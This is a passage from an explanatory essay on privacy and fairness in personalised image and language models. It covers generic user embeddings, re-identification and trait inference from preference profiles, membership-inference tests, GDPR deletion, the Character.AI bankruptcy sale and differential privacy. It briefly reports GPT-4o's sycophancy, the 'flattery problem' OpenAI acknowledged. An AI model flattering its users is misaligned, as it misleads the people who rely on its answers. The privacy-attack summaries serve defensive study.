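Training uses every recorded choice twice, once with the embedding of the person who made it and once with the generic embedding alone. The generic embedding is therefore trained on everyone's choices as if they came from one person. An unknown user gets the generic embedding with no adjustment.

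Li and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They simulated the preferences of ten annotators, so that seven always chose the longer summary and three the shorter one. After training, the model wrote long summaries for the seven and returned no text for the three, since an empty summary is the shortest possible. With the generic embedding, it wrote long summaries, much like a model trained without user information, so a newcomer who preferred short summaries would have got the long ones the majority preferred.

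An ordinary reward model learns only the share of votes, so it would predict a 70% chance that each user prefers the long summary. That is 30 percentage points too low for the majority and 70 too high for the minority.

The empty summaries also show how much harm a wrong profile can do. If one of the seven signed in under the account of one of the three, the model would return nothing. Real people's preferences are rarely so absolute, but an image generator strongly tuned towards empty backgrounds could fail the colleague in a similar way. The generic embedding would at least give the three people in the minority a readable summary.

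Keeping users separate avoids much of this. Midjourney lets one account hold several named profiles, but people have to remember to switch between them. A guest mode could apply the default and leave the owner's profile unchanged. New users could also choose from a few typical styles before rating anything. People in *PRISM-X* generally preferred being asked directly to having systems infer their preferences from their demographics or chat history.

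### The case for limits, and whose taste the default represents

Even with better separation, a company would still have to decide how far profiles should change what people get. In *Personalisation within bounds*, a 2023 preprint that they later developed into a 2024 journal article, Kirk and colleagues describe the benefits and risks of personalising language models. A personalised model could help people find and use information in ways that suit them. It could also reinforce their biases, reduce them to assumptions about their identity, and narrow the range of information they see. Drawing on their work, *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) adds that people with technical skills may benefit most and that separate streams of content may polarise society. Kirk and colleagues propose that governments and companies set limits within which users can personalise freely.

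Some of these risks are smaller for pictures. A person who sees only muted landscapes loses less than one who hears only agreeable opinions. Access could still be unequal, because a good profile takes work. Giving 200 ratings takes half an hour at the pace of the designers in Peng and colleagues' study. Tastes could also narrow if people rated only pictures their profile had already shaped. Midjourney reduces this risk by asking people to rank images from a common pool, so they keep seeing styles they wouldn't have requested.

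One reply to Kirk and colleagues is that a common default also imposes somebody's taste. According to The Decoder, Midjourney says its default fills in whatever a prompt leaves open with the combined preferences and biases of its community. After the flattery problem, OpenAI similarly acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that "a single default can't capture every preference". It planned to offer a choice of default personalities and look for more democratic ways to set the defaults.

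A common default doesn't prevent all the effects people fear from personalisation either. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Depending on the group, the chatbot had no information about them, a memory of their earlier conversations, or a summary of a survey they had filled in. People's sense of how competent, useful and close the chatbot was changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not it was personalised. Personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information about themselves.

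Developers have to justify a default as much as a profile, but faults in a default are easier to discover because many people see them at once. OpenAI, for example, recognised its mistake within days. If a profile goes wrong, only one person may see the results, and that person may like them.

The reply also doesn't weaken the case for safety rules that profiles can't change. gwern reported that many of the images Midjourney offered for ranking were sexual. A user who kept choosing them could develop a profile that favours sexual images, and anyone who borrowed the code or the account would get that tendency too. Developers can guard against this by checking every finished image with the same filter, whatever the profile or its strength. They would still have to choose whose judgement the filter follows, since people disagree about which images are harmful.

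## What stored preferences reveal about the person who gave them

A shared profile gives the colleague information about the illustrator as well as muted pictures. The part of taste that people have in common, G in the earlier notation, can't identify anyone. The illustrator's private taste, b_u, makes the profile suit the illustrator better than a crowd-trained model does, but it also makes the profile recognisable. In general, the better a profile captures someone's private taste, the easier it is to tell whose it is.

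In principle, a few numbers would be enough to identify a person. PAT, the steering system by Bai and colleagues, stores 50 weights for each user. If each weight could only be low, medium or high, and the weights were independent and free of error, 21 of them would allow about 10 billion combinations, more than the number of people alive. Real weights are correlated, and estimates from a few dozen choices are rough, so a real profile reveals much less.

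### Picking one user out of 300

Dang and colleagues tested whether users can be identified from their PPD embeddings, each of which comes from four preference pairs and their prompts. They trained a classifier to identify which of 300 users an embedding came from, and the right user was among its top 16 guesses 90% of the time. Random guessing would include the right user about 5% of the time (16 in 300). The paper's text gives no figure for the first guess alone.

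This is more than four choices alone could reveal. If all 300 people had judged the same four pairs, there would be only 16 possible patterns of answers. A classifier that listed 16 candidates for each pattern could include the right person for at most 256 of the 300, or 85%. The actual classifier must also have used something else, most likely the prompts and the pictures. Someone who keeps asking for steam trains is easy to recognise whichever train they prefer, and two sets of a Pick-a-Pic user's pairs may share a prompt. Researchers would need to give everyone the same pairs to find out how much taste alone reveals.

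The classifier chose among people whose other choices it had already seen, so the result also doesn't show that anyone could name a stranger. It would have listed 16 of those people even if the embedding had come from somebody else. A more realistic risk is that someone could link two records, such as the illustrator's profile under a real name on one site and an anonymous account on another. Finding a match is harder among more people. Cutting 300 candidates to 16 is a reduction by a factor of about 19, which would still leave some 53,000 candidates out of a million. But a company usually holds far more than four choices per user, which could make matching easier.

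### From ratings to names and traits

The classic demonstration used about 100 million film ratings that Netflix had published, from roughly 500,000 subscribers, with the names removed. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that eight ratings with approximate dates were enough to pick out 99% of the subscribers' records, even if two of the ratings were wrong. They then used public reviews on the film site IMDb to find likely matches for two subscribers.

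The method worked because few people rate the same obscure films at around the same time. A history of prompts and choices can identify a person in the same way. Storing embeddings instead of the original items doesn't necessarily remove this risk. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) reports that embeddings in recommender systems can reveal which items they represent, and that this can help identify users.

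Preferences can also expose traits of people whose names are already known. In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel predicted traits from the Facebook likes of about 58,000 volunteers. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. Given a gay man and a heterosexual man, it did so 88% of the time.

*RAID* (2025) describes how attackers usually infer undisclosed traits from preferences. The attacker collects preferences from people who have disclosed a trait, trains a classifier on them, and applies it to people who haven't. The attacker may not need a person's own choices. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) used only the films that a system recommended to each person, and inferred gender correctly for 76% of people, age group for 47% (out of seven groups) and occupation for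 21% (out of 21). About 72% of the people in that dataset are men, so always guessing "man" would predict gender nearly as well. Still, a personalised generator's pictures resemble such a list, and anyone who saw enough of them could start to guess at the profile behind them.

There is less evidence about image preferences. In *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging*, Yang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) made embeddings from 398 people's ratings of photographs and clustered the embeddings. Average personality differed between clusters. For example, people in one cluster scored high on agreeableness, and people in another scored high on extraversion and neuroticism.

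The team didn't test whether an embedding could predict a given person's traits. The differences between clusters may come partly from the method, which used a description of each person, including their personality, to choose which ratings went into their embedding. Chance would also produce some differences. With eight clusters of 50 people and five traits, the most extreme of the 40 averages would typically be about a third of a standard deviation from the overall mean.

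Other results suggest that the link between traits and taste in pictures is weak. In the same paper, adding people's personality scores to an older model raised the rank correlation between its predictions and their ratings only from 0.681 to 0.691. Demographic details also explained very little in studies by Goree and colleagues and by Rastogi and colleagues. A single choice between two pictures therefore probably reveals little about a person's age or politics, although weak clues can add up over thousands of choices. Prompts may reveal much more, since a request for a baptism invitation reveals something about the person whichever design they pick.

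Some systems store personal details directly. The preference model in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* uses demographic information instead of a user ID, so anyone who holds the profile can read that information without inferring it. Other systems infer such details. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025), a language model reads a single pair of answers and describes a person who would prefer one of them. The researchers asked for broad traits such as interests and avoided attributes such as race to limit stereotyping. A company that didn't take this precaution could act on a description that is plausible but wrong.

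### Finding out what a model was trained on

Membership inference tests whether a particular item was in a model's training data. A positive result reveals little about any one person if thousands of people supplied the data, but if the illustrator supplied all of it, the result shows that the illustrator judged that picture, and possibly whether they liked it.

Researchers usually report the AUROC, the probability that the test scores a random training item above a random item from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) tested language models tuned on preference pairs by comparing each tuned model with the one it started from. If tuning made the preferred answer much more probable relative to the rejected one, the pair was probably in the training data.

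In *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026) add noise to a picture and have an image generator predict that noise using the picture's caption. They then check whether moving the prediction slightly towards the one for a different caption would reduce the error. The error can be reduced less on pictures the generator has trained on.

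| Source | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Mistral-7B tuned with DPO on answers to technical questions | 0.93 |
| Feng and colleagues | The same, tuned by reinforcement learning | 0.52 |
| Feng and colleagues | Mistral-7B tuned with DPO on film reviews | 0.56 |
| Cha and colleagues | SDXL fine-tuned on captioned pictures, three datasets | 0.88 to 0.98 |
| Cha and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, original training data | 0.60 |

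DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, while reinforcement learning uses them only to train the reward model. Diffusion-DPO and DDPO differ in the same way, so Diffusion-DPO may expose more of a trainer's choices than DDPO does. But nobody seems to have tested preference-tuned diffusion models for such leaks. The film-review results also show that DPO doesn't always leak its training data. Feng and colleagues think that task was so easy that the model learned the general rule without memorising examples. Their theory predicts that smaller training sets are easier to detect, which would make one person's few hundred choices especially exposed.

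Even a high AUROC doesn't make a single positive result reliable. In the table's best case, the test found 72% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. If the colleague tested 100,000 pictures, 500 of which the illustrator had used, the test would flag about 360 of those and 995 others, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged pictures would be false alarms. The test works much better when the colleague already suspects a particular picture.

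The colleague would also need the model itself, because Cha and colleagues' method uses its noise predictions. Anyone who has downloaded an adapter and its base model can get these, but a customer of a hosted service usually can't. The finished pictures alone are much less useful. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) used only those and reached 0.66 for Stable Diffusion 1.4's original training data. When Cha and colleagues tried that paper's method on fine-tuned versions of the model, it scored between 0.50 and 0.52.

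Reward models can also leak information about the people whose preferences trained them. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) warns that companies increasingly share these models between applications, and that each use reveals a little of this information. A service that always delivers the highest-scoring of several images would reveal more with every request.

### New purposes and deletion

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, including personal preferences and interests. Both the original ratings and an embedding tied to an account fit that description. The regulation has special rules for data on sensitive matters such as health, religion and sexual orientation. The EU's highest court held in 2022 that these rules also cover data that reveal such things indirectly, which could include a record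 of someone repeatedly choosing certain sexual images.

A company must also state why it collects personal data, and it can't later use the data for an incompatible purpose without a new legal basis, such as consent. If the illustrator rated pictures to personalise a generator, improving that generator for everyone might count as compatible, depending largely on what the company said at the time and how the new use affects the illustrator. Selling the profile to an employer for screening applicants would be much harder to justify.

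People can ask a company to delete their data in several situations, such as after withdrawing consent. If the profile is a separate list of weights, the company can erase it. Removing one person's influence from a shared generator is harder, because training spreads it across millions of weights that everyone else's choices also changed. The only sure way to remove the illustrator's influence is to retrain the generator without their choices. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant, so tests like those in the table also matter legally.

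PAT falls between the two cases. The company could erase the illustrator's 50 weights, but the illustrator's choices also helped to train the scorer and the average weights that all users share. If the company used the version by Bai and colleagues that leaves the scorer unchanged, it would only have to erase the illustrator's weights and recalculate the average, which is a small job. But that version is about two and a half points less accurate.

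Deletion also can't recall copies. If the colleague has already downloaded the illustrator's adapter, it will keep working whatever the company erases.

### When the company is sold

The bankruptcy of Character.AI, a service for talking to chatbot characters, shows how user data can pass to a new owner. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell all or nearly all its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The sale concerned chats and accounts, not image preferences. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that, according to opponents of the sale, the data cover more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

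A Justice Department official, 39 states and Washington, D.C., asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The judge encouraged an appointment but didn't require one. The states also proposed nine conditions for handling the data, but Rijo found none of them in the 48-page contract offered to bidders (*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). By late November, 42 attorneys general were trying to block the sale.

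The winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs, was formed less than three weeks before the auction. The judge had made Character.AI reveal that an investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind the bidder. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) notes that the deal includes user accounts and that a court hearing was still to come in December.

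The buyer also gets the AI models. In *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, Jones (2026) argues that the court should first establish whether the company had the right to use the data they were trained on. Even if the court kept some users' chats out of the sale, the models would retain what they had already learned from those chats.

Selling an image service would raise the same problem. A thief who stole PAT's 50 weights without the scorer would learn little from them, but a buyer would normally get both.

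### Protections and what they cost

One protection is to keep the profile on the user's own device. Fifty weights take up only about 200 bytes, but most people can't run a large generator on a phone, and sending the weights to a server would remove the protection. Instead, the server could generate 16 images for each request, and the phone could select the one that its stored weights score highest. This would require 16 times as much computation on the server, which would still receive every prompt.

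Companies can also store less detail. With 20 weights instead of 50, PAT loses less than two points of accuracy, although 20 weights might still be enough to single people out. Another option is to add noise to what others see. Hayder et al. (2026), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, added random items to people's recommendation lists, which made gender harder to infer but also made the recommendations worse.

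Differential privacy adds enough randomness to guarantee that changing one record makes no result more than e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose an observer thinks two versions of the illustrator's record are equally likely. After seeing the result, the observer can be at most 73% sure which version is true if ε is 1, 95% if it is 3, and 99.97% if it is 8.

How much privacy protection reduces accuracy depends on whether a "record" means one choice or everything a person contributed. Protecting single choices reduces it only slightly. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tuned a language model that picked the preferred answer 63.6% of the time with ε at 1, compared with 64.8% without privacy. They assumed that only the choice is secret and that outsiders may know the prompts and answers. A standard method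 that also hides the prompts and answers reached only 55%, even with ε at 16. For image generators, the prompts may be the most revealing part.

Protecting single choices isn't enough for someone who makes hundreds, since together they can still reveal that person's taste. User-level privacy covers all of them at once. The simplest method flips some choices at random before training. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that a person's m choices must then share the allowance, so the software keeps each one with probability

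e^(ε/m) / (1 + e^(ε/m))

Suppose the illustrator makes 50 choices and ε is 3. The software keeps each choice with probability 0.515 and flips it otherwise. The illustrator picks the muted picture 73% of the time, but that share will be about 50.7% in the altered record, give or take about seven points by chance. A model that follows the majority in the record would get the illustrator's preference right only 54% of the time, and would correctly predict about 52% of the illustrator's later choices, compared with 73% without the flipping.

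Preferences that many people share are much easier to detect in the altered records. Suppose 1,800 people make 50 choices each and favour normal hands 90% of the time. In the altered records, that figure would be about 51.2%. With 90,000 choices, chance moves it by less than 0.2 points, so the developer would still learn that people want normal hands.

More sophisticated methods add the noise during training. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on text summaries, with 50 choices from each of 1,800 users and GPT-4 as the judge. Their tuned model beat the untuned one 63% of the time with ε at 8, but only 39% of the time with ε at 3, where tuning made it worse.

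User-level privacy can therefore protect the illustrator's contribution to a model that many people train, but not a generator tuned by the illustrator alone. It would require that generator to come out nearly the same if someone else had made all the choices, so the generator could not learn the illustrator's taste. The illustrator can still limit what the colleague receives by sharing an edited list of visual attributes, like those in ViPer, which would reveal less than an adapter trained on 500 judgements.
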